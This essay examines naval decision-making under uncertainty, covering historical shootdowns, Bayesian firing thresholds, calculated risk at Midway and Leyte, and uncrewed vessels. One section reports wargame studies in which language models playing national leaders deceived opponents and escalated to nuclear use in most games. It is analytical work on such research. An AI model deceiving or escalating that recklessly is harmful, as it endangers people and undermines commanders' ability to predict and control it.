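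Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, looked for this pattern in the Navy. They interviewed officers who had served in the combat information centres of Aegis cruisers about 14 real incidents, and classified the decisions in each account. Most of the officers' effort went into working out what was happening. In 87% of those judgments they matched what they saw to something they already knew, and in about 12% they built a story to explain it. They usually chose an action quickly, and compared alternatives in only about 4% of cases.

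One captain did need a story to work out what a contact intended. Two Iranian F-4 fighters were circling near his cruiser and turned on the radars used to aim their weapons. The rules allowed him to fire, but he could not imagine why a pilot who meant to attack would first make himself so conspicuous. He decided that the fighters were harassing him, and they flew away.

These figures describe how officers decide but give little evidence of how well they decide. The interviews also depended on memory and on people's ability to explain their own judgments, which is sometimes poor.

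TADMUS researchers used such findings to design displays. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a prototype for commanders facing ambiguous contacts close to shore with little time. The designers built the display around how captains and tactical action officers already worked, rather than making them compare options. It showed a contact's recent history, so that officers could see when an aircraft was climbing, and listed evidence against the current identification beside the evidence for it. On the Vincennes, that list would have shown the altitude, the civil code and the absence of fighter radar signals in one place.

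### HMS Gloucester, 1991

In Klein's best-known naval case, an officer was right but could not explain why. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was guarding American ships off Kuwait. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, who ran its air defence, saw a radar contact leave the coast and head towards the ships. American A-6 attack aircraft had been returning by that route for days, often with their IFF (identification friend or foe) switched off. The contact was about the same size and speed as an A-6 on Riley's radar, which did not show height.

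Riley believed almost at once that the contact was a missile. A second radar, which could measure height, took about forty seconds to find it and measured its height at around 1,000 feet, lower than the A-6s usually flew. Riley ordered the ship to fire, and its missiles destroyed an Iraqi Silkworm that was probably about a minute from its target. The crew waited hours to learn whether they had hit a missile or killed two American airmen.

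Riley told Klein that the contact had seemed to accelerate as it left the coast, but the recordings showed no acceleration. A later analysis suggested that he might have noticed how far from the coast the contact first appeared. Radar echoes from the land hide anything near the shore, and they hide a low object for longer, so the missile first appeared further out to sea than an A-6 would have. An officer used to A-6s might have perceived this as unusual speed.

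The explanation is plausible but nobody can check it, and the case is famous partly because it turned out well. The petty officer on the Vincennes was just as sure. A correct intuition and a false one may feel the same to the person who has them, so a captain needs other grounds for trusting an officer's intuition, such as how often that officer has been right about that kind of contact. A program could easily use the distance at which a contact first appears, but before that night a designer would have had little reason to include it.

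### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser was responsible for the carrier's air defence. The two crew of one jet ejected, and the jet was lost. The second missile passed a plane's length or two behind another jet. The cruiser's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

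The Gettysburg's crew knew that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and cruise missiles at the group that night. They wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Their screens labelled the jets "unknown", and the team inferred from this that the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

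The jets were "unknown" because several systems had failed or were working poorly. The ship's IFF had malfunctioned, and Link 16, the data network that connects ships and fighters, had been down for about three hours that evening. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, the radar aircraft overhead had a fault, and the watch was changing. The officers and sailors on duty did not know that the IFF had stopped working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They therefore took the lack of a friendly reply as information about the aircraft, when their own ship's malfunction had caused it.

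The investigators still put most of the blame on people. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", meaning people willing to challenge a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

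Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the strike group didn't order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. A ship that may act unless a senior officer objects is also free to act when that officer is too confused to object.

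### When to fire

All four captains or their officers had to balance the same two errors. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile. Let C_false be the cost of shooting down something harmless, and C_miss the cost of letting an attack through. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the better choice when

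p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This leaves out a good deal, including the chance that the ship's own missile misses. But it separates how likely an attack was from how likely it needed to be to justify firing. People arguing about these incidents tend to confuse the two.

Suppose a wrongful shootdown is three times as bad as a missed attack, so the threshold for firing is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Suppose also that one in 50 unidentified aircraft in this area is an attacker. Before the captain has any evidence about a particular aircraft, the odds that it is an attacker are 1 to 49. The aircraft then does something that an attacker is 60 times as likely to do as an innocent aircraft. Multiplying the odds by 60 gives 60 to 49, a probability of 0.55. This is below the threshold, so the captain should hold fire even though the aircraft is more likely than not to be hostile.

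Suppose the captain then receives another cue, one that is five times as likely if the contact is an attacker. If it is independent of the first cue, the odds become 300 to 49, the probability of an attack rises to 0.86, and the captain should fire. If it only repeats the first cue, the probability stays at 0.55. On the Vincennes, three other people supported the report that the aircraft was descending, and Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Four people on a shared circuit may all be repeating one piece of evidence, and a captain who counts it four times will be far too confident.

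The starting probability that a contact is hostile matters as much as the evidence. If one unidentified aircraft in 20 is an attacker, the first cue alone raises the probability of an attack to 0.76, and the captain fires. If only one in 500 is, both cues together raise it to only about 0.38. Intelligence warnings like those before the 4 July weekend change the starting probability, but a captain can't judge from a vague warning how far to move it.

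By the same arithmetic, the Stark's crew had a stronger case for not shooting than the Navy allowed. After 330 flights with no attack on an American warship, a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next flight would attack might be about 1 in 330. Evidence 60 times more likely to come from an attacker than from a harmless aircraft would have raised that to only 15%. But the threshold can be worked out for any precaution, and calling a pilot by radio or arming the chaff does little harm if the aircraft isn't attacking. If a needless alarm is a hundredth as bad as a missed attack, the crew should take such precautions whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. On these figures, Moncrief was right not to fire early, but he made a serious mistake when he told the operator to wait.

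### What waiting is worth

A captain can also wait and learn more. In the example, the probability of an attack is 0.55. Let C_miss be 1 and C_false be 3. Firing now has an expected loss of 1.35, and never firing has an expected loss of 0.55. Suppose the captain sends one more warning, which 90% of attackers would ignore but only 18% of innocent pilots would. If the pilot ignores it, the probability of an attack rises to 0.86 and the captain fires. If the pilot turns away, it falls to 0.13 and the captain holds fire. The expected loss with the warning is about 0.30, which is 0.25 lower than the expected loss of never firing, a reduction of nearly half.

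Waiting is dangerous if the aircraft is an attacker, because the shot may then come too late. With these figures, the warning is still worth sending unless the chance of a late shot is above about one half.

Mathematicians call the general form of this problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state (hostile or not) is hidden, each action changes what the captain will see next, and the captain carries forward a probability. If V_t(p) is the lowest expected cost available at time t, then

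V_t(p) = min { (1 − p) × C_false, p × C_miss, c_t + E[V_{t+1}(p′)] }

The three terms are the losses from firing now, never firing, and waiting. c_t is the loss from the delay, p′ is the probability after the next observation, and E is the average over the possible results of that observation. A program solves the equation backwards from the last moment when a shot could still work. This is easy with one contact, but programs have to approximate when there are thirty contacts, a limited number of missiles and an enemy who reacts.

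Rogers did wait when his air-defence officer wanted to fire at 20 miles, because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. He used the time sensibly, but the next report he received was false. He also learned less from the unanswered warnings than he supposed. Some went out on a military frequency, and several addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer. If nearly all attackers and nearly all airliners would ignore a call, silence barely helps to distinguish them.

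Aiming a fire-control radar at the aircraft has a similar weakness. A fighter pilot has equipment to detect the radar and may turn away, as the Mirage pilot might have done off the Stark, but an airliner has no such equipment and will fly straight on. A good warning must be one that an innocent pilot will notice, understand and have time to obey.

### What software improves and where it fails

The Vincennes case is the best evidence for giving more of this work to a machine. Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly throughout, and fear could not have caused a program comparing successive readings to mistake a climb for a dive. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on the system's data alone. Software also applies the same weights at any hour, and it can track which reports come from the same source if it is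 designed to.

Fogarty had good reason to say only "might not". Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately but could not tell what type it was, and Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never expected it to. An operator, following procedure, had already entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy". A program that started from that assumption and the weekend's intelligence warnings could have calculated everything correctly and still recommended firing.

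Programs get their starting probabilities from past cases, which don't include an enemy's first attack of a new kind. Nothing in those 330 Iraqi flights would have led a program to predict an attack from the 331st. Opponents can also learn what the program looks for. If airliners send civil codes and fly in airways, an attacker who does both will look innocent, and once enough attackers do so, these signs will no longer help anyone identify airliners. This can fool a person too, but an enemy who finds a trick that works on a program can expect it to keep working until the programmers change the program.

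The Gettysburg illustrates a different failure. Suppose a working IFF gets a reply from 99 friendly aircraft in 100 and never gets a friendly reply from a missile. A missile is then 100 times likelier than a friendly aircraft to be silent. In the middle of a raid, when perhaps one unknown contact in ten is hostile, silence raises the probability that a contact is hostile to 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.75. If there is a 30% chance that the ship's own IFF is broken, silence is only about three times likelier from a missile, and the probability is 0.27. A program that assumes its IFF works will still report 0.92, and the captain can't tell from that number that the program has ignored a possible fault. Designers can add this possibility, and after the Gettysburg they presumably will, but they can't add every possibility, and they tend to leave out those that nobody has encountered yet.

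During the missile attack that the Gloucester stopped, the battleship USS Missouri fired chaff as a decoy. The frigate USS Jarrett had an automatic gun built to shoot at objects that looked like incoming missiles. It targeted the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

Software that misidentifies contacts can make the same mistake on every ship that carries it, whereas people make such mistakes one ship at a time. TWZ reports that a senior Navy officer told reporters the IFF fault behind the Gettysburg incident was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

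Shared software also removes a safeguard. Off Bandar Abbas, two captains reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, and the captain of the Sides was right. If he and Rogers had spoken for thirty seconds, the disagreement might have saved the airliner. Two uncrewed vessels running the same program on the same shared track would have reached the same conclusion, and a commander ashore might have mistaken that for independent confirmation. Fleets could keep some of that protection by using programs from different developers, or by keeping each vessel's sensor data separate until it has made its own assessment. Both are expensive, and both conflict with the Navy's usual preference for common equipment and a common picture.

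### Who sets the costs

The three-to-one ratio is a value judgment about how many strangers' lives a ship may put at risk to protect its own crew and the ships it guards. Captains seldom express it as a number. They learn it from the rules of engagement, briefings, and what happened to earlier captains who misjudged it.

The ratio can change quickly. Before the attack on the Stark, commanders in the Gulf worried about embarrassing incidents, such as shooting down an Iraqi aircraft that meant no harm. Afterwards they told captains that protecting their ships was an unambiguous responsibility. These instructions in effect lowered the threshold, though nobody announced a new one. Crowe wrote that Rogers had done "what his nation expected of him", which places much of the choice above the captain. In the Red Sea, according to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, ships under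 air attack were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". Such an order requires aircraft to prove they are friendly, which is tolerable only if friendly aircraft can do so reliably.

If an uncrewed vessel fails to recognize an attack, the only loss may be the hull. If shooting down an airliner is 100 times worse than losing the boat, the threshold is 0.99, and the boat should nearly always accept being hit. If the same boat is guarding a carrier with five thousand people aboard, most of C_miss comes from the possible loss of their lives, and the threshold is much lower. A manufacturer therefore cannot fix the threshold in advance, because it depends on what the vessel is protecting and may have to change during a mission, perhaps when the radio link is down.

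In any program that fires when the probability that a contact is hostile reaches a threshold p, a wrongful shootdown counts as p / (1 − p) times as bad as a missed attack. A threshold of 0.9 means the shootdown is nine times as bad, and a threshold of 0.5 means the two are equally bad. An engineer who adjusts the threshold until false alarms in a test fall to an acceptable level has chosen this ratio, possibly without knowing it. An admiral who wants to make that choice can at least ask for the threshold and calculate the ratio.

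## Deciding how much risk to accept

A captain also has to decide how much danger to put her own ship in. The captain in the strait had to decide this when a tanker broke down in water that might be mined, and a threshold for firing would not have helped her. Navies mostly leave such decisions to the captain, but in 1942 one admiral wrote down how he wanted his commanders to make them.

### Calculated risk at Midway

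In the spring of 1942 American code breakers predicted that Japan would send four or five aircraft carriers to attack Midway, an American-held atoll northwest of Hawaii. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, had two carriers ready for battle and a third, the Yorktown, badly damaged. The historian Craig Symonds, writing in Navy Times, thinks few people would have blamed Nimitz for letting the Japanese take the atoll and recapturing it once he had more carriers. Allied strategy put Germany first, and Nimitz's superior, Admiral Ernest King, had directed that the carriers "not be unduly risked", according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Battle of Midway*. Nimitz chose to fight, and Parshall (2022), in *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?*, cites new evidence that he would have done so even with two carriers against five.

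Just before the Battle of Midway, Nimitz told his task force commanders, Frank Jack Fletcher and Raymond Spruance, to follow "the principle of calculated risk". They were to avoid exposing their ships to a superior enemy "without good prospect of inflicting, as a result of such exposure, greater damage" (quoted in 19FortyFive). According to a U.S. Navy history, this left no doubt about how much risk was acceptable. That seems overstated, because Nimitz did not say how good the prospect had to be, and each commander had to estimate the damage on both sides. But he did tell them what to compare, and he gave them permission to take chances. Rubel (2015), in *Deconstructing Nimitz's Principle of Calculated Risk*, defines a calculated risk as going ahead without being sure of success, after weighing the odds and the consequences of failure.

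Spruance was bold and cautious on the same day. On the morning of 4 June he launched full strikes at close to his aircraft's maximum range, hoping to catch the Japanese carriers while they were recovering their own planes (Cox, *The Victory—Barely*, 2017). By evening American dive-bombers had wrecked all four carriers. Spruance's staff wanted to chase the rest of the fleet westward, but he took his ships east. In the dark his carriers could make little use of their aircraft, and he had no battleships. In the *Task Force 16 Action Report* (U.S. Pacific Fleet, 1942), he wrote that he did not feel justified in "risking a night encounter with possibly superior enemy forces". He also wanted to be close enough to Midway by morning to break up a landing or resume the chase.

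Critics called this too prudent. Hughes notes in *Clear Purpose, Comprehensive Execution* that historians later found the Japanese had sent a surface force to meet the Americans that night. Spruance could not have known that, so it is better to judge him on what he knew. He thought a fifth carrier might be nearby, and by turning east he lost a few hours but kept both of his options open for the morning.

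### McClusky's fuel

Wade McClusky, the flight leader of the Enterprise's dive-bombers, had a harder decision that morning. His 33 aircraft had burned a lot of fuel circling over the ships while the crew struggled to launch the rest of the strike. At 7:45 Spruance sent him off without it. At 9:20 McClusky reached the place where he expected to find the carriers, but the sea was empty. He could go back to the Enterprise, fly to Midway, which was closer, or keep looking. At least one of his pilots already believed they did not have enough fuel to get home.

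McClusky kept looking. He searched north because American patrol planes were covering the waters west of Midway and he believed he would have heard if the carriers were south of him, according to Warfare History Network. Two of his aircraft ran out of fuel and came down in the sea. At 9:55 he saw a Japanese destroyer hurrying north alone, guessed it was catching up with the carriers, and followed its course. Ten minutes later he found them. His bombers and the Yorktown's left three carriers burning. About half of the Enterprise's dive-bombers ditched, damaged or out of fuel.

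As a rough illustration, suppose that searching for another half hour would lose McClusky 15 aircraft that would otherwise get home, and that sinking a carrier is worth 100 dive-bombers. The search is then worthwhile if the chance of finding and sinking a carrier is above 15%. But this calculation leaves out the danger of turning back while the Japanese were preparing to attack the American carriers. If sinking one Japanese carrier would also prevent expected American losses equivalent to 50 dive-bombers, the necessary chance falls to 10%. A program that assigns no loss to returning to base will turn back too readily in this kind of fight.

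The Hornet's air group had less luck with a similar gamble. All ten of its fighters ran out of fuel and ditched, and only the torpedo squadron, which John Waldron had led away from the group, found the Japanese. Historians still argue about which way the group flew. Cox calls the simultaneous arrival of the three successful squadrons "a total fluke". McClusky still deserves credit because he kept revising his estimate of where the carriers were as the fuel ran down. Software could do this well, but it would have to know, as he did, that patrol planes were searching and that their silence was evidence about where the carriers were.

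### Kurita turns back

Historians still disagree about Japanese Vice Admiral Takeo Kurita's decision to turn away from Leyte Gulf in October 1944. American forces had landed on Leyte in the Philippines, and Kurita had orders to break into the gulf with his battleships and cruisers and destroy the landing force. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogation Nav No. 9* (1945) records him telling American interrogators that he had expected to lose more than half his ships there.

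On the morning of 25 October, off Samar, Kurita met a group of small escort carriers and mistook them for large fleet carriers. He fought them for two hours, and American ships and aircraft crippled three of his heavy cruisers. After regrouping, he headed for the gulf again, but at 12:35 he turned north without entering it.

Stille, in *Kurita's Controversial Decision*, calls Kurita's decision to turn back from Leyte Gulf the most courageous Japanese command decision of the battle. The invasion fleet had already put more than 132,000 men ashore and left, and one of Kurita's aircraft reported only 35 transports in the gulf. Going in would probably have killed most of his roughly 15,000 men for very little. Filipoff, in *Kurita Presses On*, considers what might have happened if Kurita had recognised the escort carriers and sailed straight past them. In this scenario he beats the American battleships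 and shells the beachhead for about two hours, but probably loses his whole force. The scenario depends on a different choice more than five hours before he turned back, so it doesn't quite answer Stille.

Kurita denied that he had turned away for fear of losses. He said destruction was "neither here nor there" and the question was "what good I could do in the Bay". His chief of staff, Tomiji Koyanagi, gave six reasons for the turn in USSBS's *Interrogation Nav No. 35* (1945), including fuel and the near-destruction of another Japanese force that was to enter the gulf from the south. Kurita said that fuel had not counted against entering the gulf, and that he had not yet heard about the other force when he turned. Their accounts differed even though the two men had been on the same flagship and only a year had passed.

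The withdrawal looks sound by Nimitz's test, since Kurita faced a superior enemy with little prospect of doing greater damage. But Kurita answered to Admiral Soemu Toyoda, who had decided that reaching the gulf was worth losing most of the fleet and had ordered him on when he turned back temporarily the day before. Kurita had no authority to change the losses Toyoda would accept, but he could reasonably change his estimate of what they would achieve, and by his own account he did. A program with Toyoda's priorities and a fresh report of 35 transports might also have turned back, but it would have gone in if its designers had simply assigned a large value to reaching the gulf.

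### Where caution comes from

Only some of the sources of human caution disappear with the crew. A captain who commands from ashore no longer fears for her own life. Designers do not need to program a substitute for that fear, but they do need another way to produce the vigilance it causes, such as checking the chart twice.

Taking the crew off a ship removes only part of the need to protect people. A tanker's sailors may depend on a USV, and technicians may have to board it when it breaks down. At Midway, Spruance's destroyer Monaghan rescued the crew of a patrol plane that had come down in the sea. Spruance then sent the ship back for the plane's bombsight, risking a crewed ship to recover equipment. Software that can request a tow or a recovery needs an explicit weight for the danger to the people who respond.

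A ship's scarcity matters just as much when it has no crew. Wirtz (2025), in *Get the People Off the Boat*, recalls that on D-Day American destroyers went so close to shore to fire on German guns that many touched bottom. He thinks commanders rarely take such risks now because the Navy has so few ships, and each would take years and billions of dollars to replace. Holmes (2022) suggests that Nimitz, if he commanded in the Pacific today, might stay on the defensive more or less permanently. Yet Nimitz had very few carriers in 1942 and fought anyway, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

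Scarcity is also the easiest source of caution to replace with a number, as long as someone keeps the number up to date. At one loss a week, the thirty medium USVs that the US Navy has ordered would last seven months, and well before they ran out the Navy should value each remaining hull at far more than the roughly $40 million it agreed to pay.

Captains also worry about their careers, which losing a ship can end. This can make them more cautious than their navy would like, and removing that extra caution may be an improvement. But the worry also makes them careful about harm to other people, such as a foreign crew or the diplomats who have to explain an incident, and software needs an explicit penalty for that harm. Some of the career worry will probably shift to the officers ashore who set the value of a boat, and they may set it high because losing boats won't help them get promoted.

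### The instruction as an inequality

Nimitz asked his commanders to compare expected damage on the two sides, which is easy to write for a machine. Let p_hit be the chance that a mission disables the target and V_target the target's value. Let p_loss be the chance of losing the vessel and V_own its value. The vessel should go if

p_hit × V_target > p_loss × V_own

Suppose a USV is worth 1, and a mission has a 60% chance of losing it and a 20% chance of disabling a ship worth 5. The expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and the expected loss is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the USV should go.

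Now suppose that the enemy captures the boat in 10% of missions (included in the 60%), and that losing the secrets aboard would be as bad as losing eight more boats. The expected loss rises to 0.6 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.4, which is more than 1.0, so the boat should stay.

When Fletcher had to leave the crippled Yorktown at Midway, he posted a destroyer beside her with orders to sink her if necessary to keep the Japanese from capturing her, according to a U.S. Navy narrative of the battle. A boat can carry explosives or erase its own memory for the same purpose. In the example, equipment that prevents three in four captures would cut the chance of capture from 10% to 2.5% and the expected loss to 0.8, which is low enough to send the boat. Sending it is worth the risk only if the chance of capture is below 5%, but probably no one could tell 5% from 10% until a few dozen boats had been lost.

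The inequality leaves out part of what Nimitz wrote. He wanted a "good prospect" of doing greater damage, and many officers would not describe a 20% chance that way. A strict reader of his instruction might refuse the first mission even though it is worthwhile on average. A fleet can improve the prospect by sending more boats, but each extra boat adds less. If we ignore capture and assume that each boat succeeds or fails independently, three boats sent at the same ship have a 49% chance of disabling it. A fourth would add only 0.51 to the expected gain, because the other three may already have disabled the ship. That is less than the loss of 0.6 from sending it, so it should not go. But if each boat applied the inequality without knowing what the others were doing, the fourth would go, and so would any further boats.

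### When the average misleads

The average outcome is a fair guide when a navy runs many similar missions and can absorb each loss, but a poor one when a single loss could end the campaign, because the navy would not get to run the remaining missions. If each mission has a 1% chance of such a loss, the chance of at least one in a hundred missions is 63%. For the US Navy, losing all three of its carriers at Midway would have been much more than three times as bad as losing one.

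A tail-risk measure looks only at the worst outcomes. One common measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 90% level it is the average loss across the worst 10% of outcomes. In general, if q(u) is the loss that outcomes do not exceed with probability u, then

CVaR at level α = (1 / (1 − α)) × the integral of q(u) from α to 1

In the USV mission with capture, the boat comes home in 40% of cases and the navy loses nothing. In 50% the boat sinks and the navy loses 1. In the other 10% the enemy captures it and the navy loses 9, for the boat and its secrets. The average loss is 1.4, and the CVaR at 90% is 9. A second mission has a 70% chance of losing a larger boat worth 2, with nothing secret aboard. Its average loss is also 1.4, but its CVaR is only 2. A commander who could absorb a loss of 2 but not 9 should treat these missions very differently, but the inequality alone doesn't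 distinguish between them.

A commander can therefore require that the expected gain exceed the expected loss and that the CVaR stay below a stated limit, say 4. The mission with capture fails both requirements. With the equipment that prevents three captures in four, the expected loss is 0.8 and the CVaR falls to 3, so the boat may go.

This still relies on estimates of rare events, which are usually the least reliable. Spruance did not know the chance of meeting a superior force that night either. He chose a course that would leave him able to fight in the morning whether or not one was there. Designers could reasonably give a program a similar preference for actions that preserve its options when its estimates are poor.

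### Vessels built to be lost

Wirtz wants navies to build vessels that commanders can risk deliberately. Each type would do a single job and last perhaps five to seven years. He would spend money on weapons before protection, and he would never provide for a crew, because accommodation makes a boat expensive and nobody wants to lose an expensive boat. When a missile-carrying USV has fired all its missiles, its commander could send it home to rearm or, unlike a destroyer captain, send it forward as a decoy.

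Wirtz's arithmetic depends on price. A new frigate would cost about $1.2 billion, and he thinks the same money should buy thirty or more large USVs, each with ten antiship missiles. That is $40 million apiece, about the same as the Navy's medium USVs, though he had larger vessels in mind. If an armed one costs three times as much, the fleet shrinks to ten and commanders will start protecting them.

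Jonathan Panter doubts that expendable vessels are safe to use in a crisis. Many naval officers assume that a clash over an uncrewed vessel will stay small because nobody dies. In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter calls this a moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risks because one is insured. A government that thinks its boats are harmless to lose may send them closer to an opponent's coast, and the opponent may take that as preparation for an attack. Panter worries particularly about small, unarmed sonar craft. Enough of them could make a country fear for its hidden missile submarines, and it might then use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

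He also thinks intentions will be harder to read. If a boat crosses a line, its owner may have ordered it to or its software may have made a mistake, and the owner can claim a mistake either way. Some boats that look empty may have a few people aboard, since the Navy has planned to keep small crews on its larger vessels for years while it works out the technology. An opponent who fires on a boat that seems empty could kill them.

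Uncrewed vessels also signal less commitment to allies. Navies station ships near allies partly to show that they would fight, and Panter argues in *The Navy's New Unmanned Fleet Need a Captain on Deck* (The National Interest, 2023) that risking an uncrewed vessel hardly compares with risking a destroyer and her crew. He allows that large armed USVs could still deter by adding firepower.

Much of this disagreement arises because Wirtz and Panter have different situations in mind. Wirtz is mostly writing about a war that has started, where a boat that can draw fire is useful. Panter is mostly writing about the weeks before a war, when the same boat may provoke a fight or fail to prevent one. Both can be right, so the weight an autonomous boat gives to its own survival should depend on the political situation, and a low weight could be especially dangerous during a crisis.

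### Losses and seizures so far

Some evidence suggests that governments react mildly to losing uncrewed craft. Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone in 2019, and in March 2023 a Russian fighter broke the propeller of an MQ-9 over the Black Sea and forced it down. The United States did not retaliate militarily either time. Panter contrasts the second case with one in late 2022, when Russian aircraft almost shot down a crewed British aircraft. American officials thought that near miss could have had severe consequences.

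The United States has also recovered seized craft at sea without firing. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea while an American survey ship was trying to recover it, and returned it five days later. In August 2022 an Iranian vessel began towing away an American Saildrone, a small sailing USV, and let go when a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later an Iranian frigate picked up two more and released them the next day, with American destroyers nearby. But the United States sent people to recover the boats Iran took, so they were less expendable than they looked. The other side also keeps whatever it learned from a craft it returns.

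Erik Lin-Greenberg's experimental wargames on drones and escalation support this. Panter summarises one finding as suggesting that uncrewed aircraft may reduce escalation, because the public is less likely to demand revenge when no pilot has died. Panter warns against applying this to ships. After an attempted hack, a drone is back at base within hours and engineers can examine it, but a ship may stay at sea for weeks with nobody able to tell whether it failed or an enemy interfered. If the ship is part of a network, damage to it may also affect the other vessels.

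There are few such cases, and both sides chose them to some extent. Governments seize gliders and small sailing drones partly because they expect a mild response. Nobody knows how the United States would respond in peacetime to losing a $40 million vessel full of missiles.

### How language models gamble

A navy could also have a language model weigh the risks and choose an action based on the orders and the situation. The choice would then depend partly on how much risk the model tends to accept, which nobody has set as a number.

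Some experiments have tried to measure how much risk language models accept. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that at least one side made nuclear signals in 95% of the 21 games, used tactical nuclear weapons in 95%, and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes a wargame with older models, in which all five escalated in ways that were difficult to predict.

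League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but didn't get it. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. Over several turns they avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then raised the stakes, partly by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

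Payne's 95% comes from games in which models played national leaders with nuclear weapons. A model in charge of a USV would have far fewer options, so the figure should not be read as the chance that it would start a war. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people would escalate in the same game under the same rules. Human players in a wargame know that nobody will die, so they may gamble more than they would at sea.

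The difference between the experiments is more worrying for a navy than either result. If a model is cautious in one scenario and reckless in another, and nobody can say which detail caused the change, a commander can't predict what it will do in a third. An experiment closer to a captain's work would give models and naval officers the same mission many times, changing only the chance of capture. With the values in the example above, anyone deciding by the average outcome should stop sending the boat once that chance passes 5%. A model that stopped at 2% would be cautious and one that stopped at 20% would be reckless, but a commander could plan for either. She couldn't plan for a model that stopped at 2% when the briefing mentioned boats lost and at 20% when it mentioned boats saved.

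## Departing from orders to serve their purpose

By evening the captain in the strait cannot reach the admiral, and she must either wait where she was ordered to or go after the tankers. She could easily follow the order, but she has to decide whether following it would still achieve what the admiral wanted.

US joint doctrine, as quoted by McGeehan in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*, calls on subordinates to use "disciplined initiative". This means taking action that wasn't ordered but serves the commander's intent and stays within its limits. Splitting it into steps makes it easier to compare people with machines. First, the captain notices that the admiral's order assumed the tankers would pass the waiting point, and that they no longer will. She recalls the order's purpose, which is to get the tankers to open water with an escort between them and the hostile coast. She looks for another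 way to serve it, such as catching up with them on the new route. She checks the limits, which might include neutral waters or another ship that is counting on finding her where she was told to be. Then she acts, and reports what she has done as soon as she can get a message through.

Experienced officers probably do several of these at once, but a person or machine can fail at any one while doing the rest well.

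### Nelson leaves the line

On 14 February 1797 Admiral Sir John Jervis, with 15 British ships of the line, met a much larger Spanish fleet off Cape St Vincent in Portugal. Sailing warships carried most of their guns along their sides, so fleets fought in a line, each ship following the one ahead. *The Emergence of Horatio Nelson* (Mewett, 2017) describes how Jervis took his line through a gap in the Spanish fleet and cut eight ships off from the other 17. Just after noon he ordered his ships to "tack in succession", which meant that each would sail on to the place where the leader had turned, then turn and follow it towards the larger group.

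This was too slow. The wind shifted, a gap of nearly two miles opened between the five leading ships and Jervis's flagship, and the 17 Spanish ships began to pass behind the British rear, which was still sailing away from them. Shortly before one o'clock Jervis signalled the Britannia, at the head of the rear division, to tack, and told the whole fleet to take suitable stations and engage. The Britannia did not respond, probably because nobody aboard could read the signal through the smoke. Commodore Horatio Nelson was in the Captain, third from the end of the line. He left the line and attacked the Spanish ships almost alone until others joined him. The British captured four ships, and Nelson led the boarding parties that took two of them.

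In *A Few Remarks Relative to Myself in the Captain*, Nelson covers the first three steps in one sentence. He saw the Spanish turn, evidently to rejoin their separated division or escape, and left the line "to prevent either of their schemes". He also weighed the odds, calling it an "apparently, but not in reality, unequal contest". Mewett attributes this confidence to the better training of British crews. Nelson could leave his report until dusk, when he went aboard the flagship and Jervis embraced him.

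He was also taking a legal risk. After an action in 1744, a court martial had condemned Admiral Mathews for breaking the line to attack the enemy and condemned captains for not following him, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Nelson and Court Martial Tradition* (1929) recounts.

Historians disagree about whether Horatio Nelson disobeyed orders. For nearly two centuries, most described his move as a brilliant act of disobedience. Mewett prefers the view that he was carrying out what Jervis plainly wanted, since the signal to take suitable stations allowed it and the two men may already have discussed sending ships from the rear to help the front. John Nelson writes in *The Battle of Cape St. Vincent* that Horatio Nelson left the line before that signal and only later said he had anticipated it. Neither version of Horatio Nelson's own account mentions the signal, and the published one contrasts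 his move with the order to tack in succession. This supports the case for disobedience, although he was writing for an audience and had good reason to present the decision as his own. If he and Jervis had discussed such a move beforehand, a record of the signals would omit the most important part of his authority to make it.
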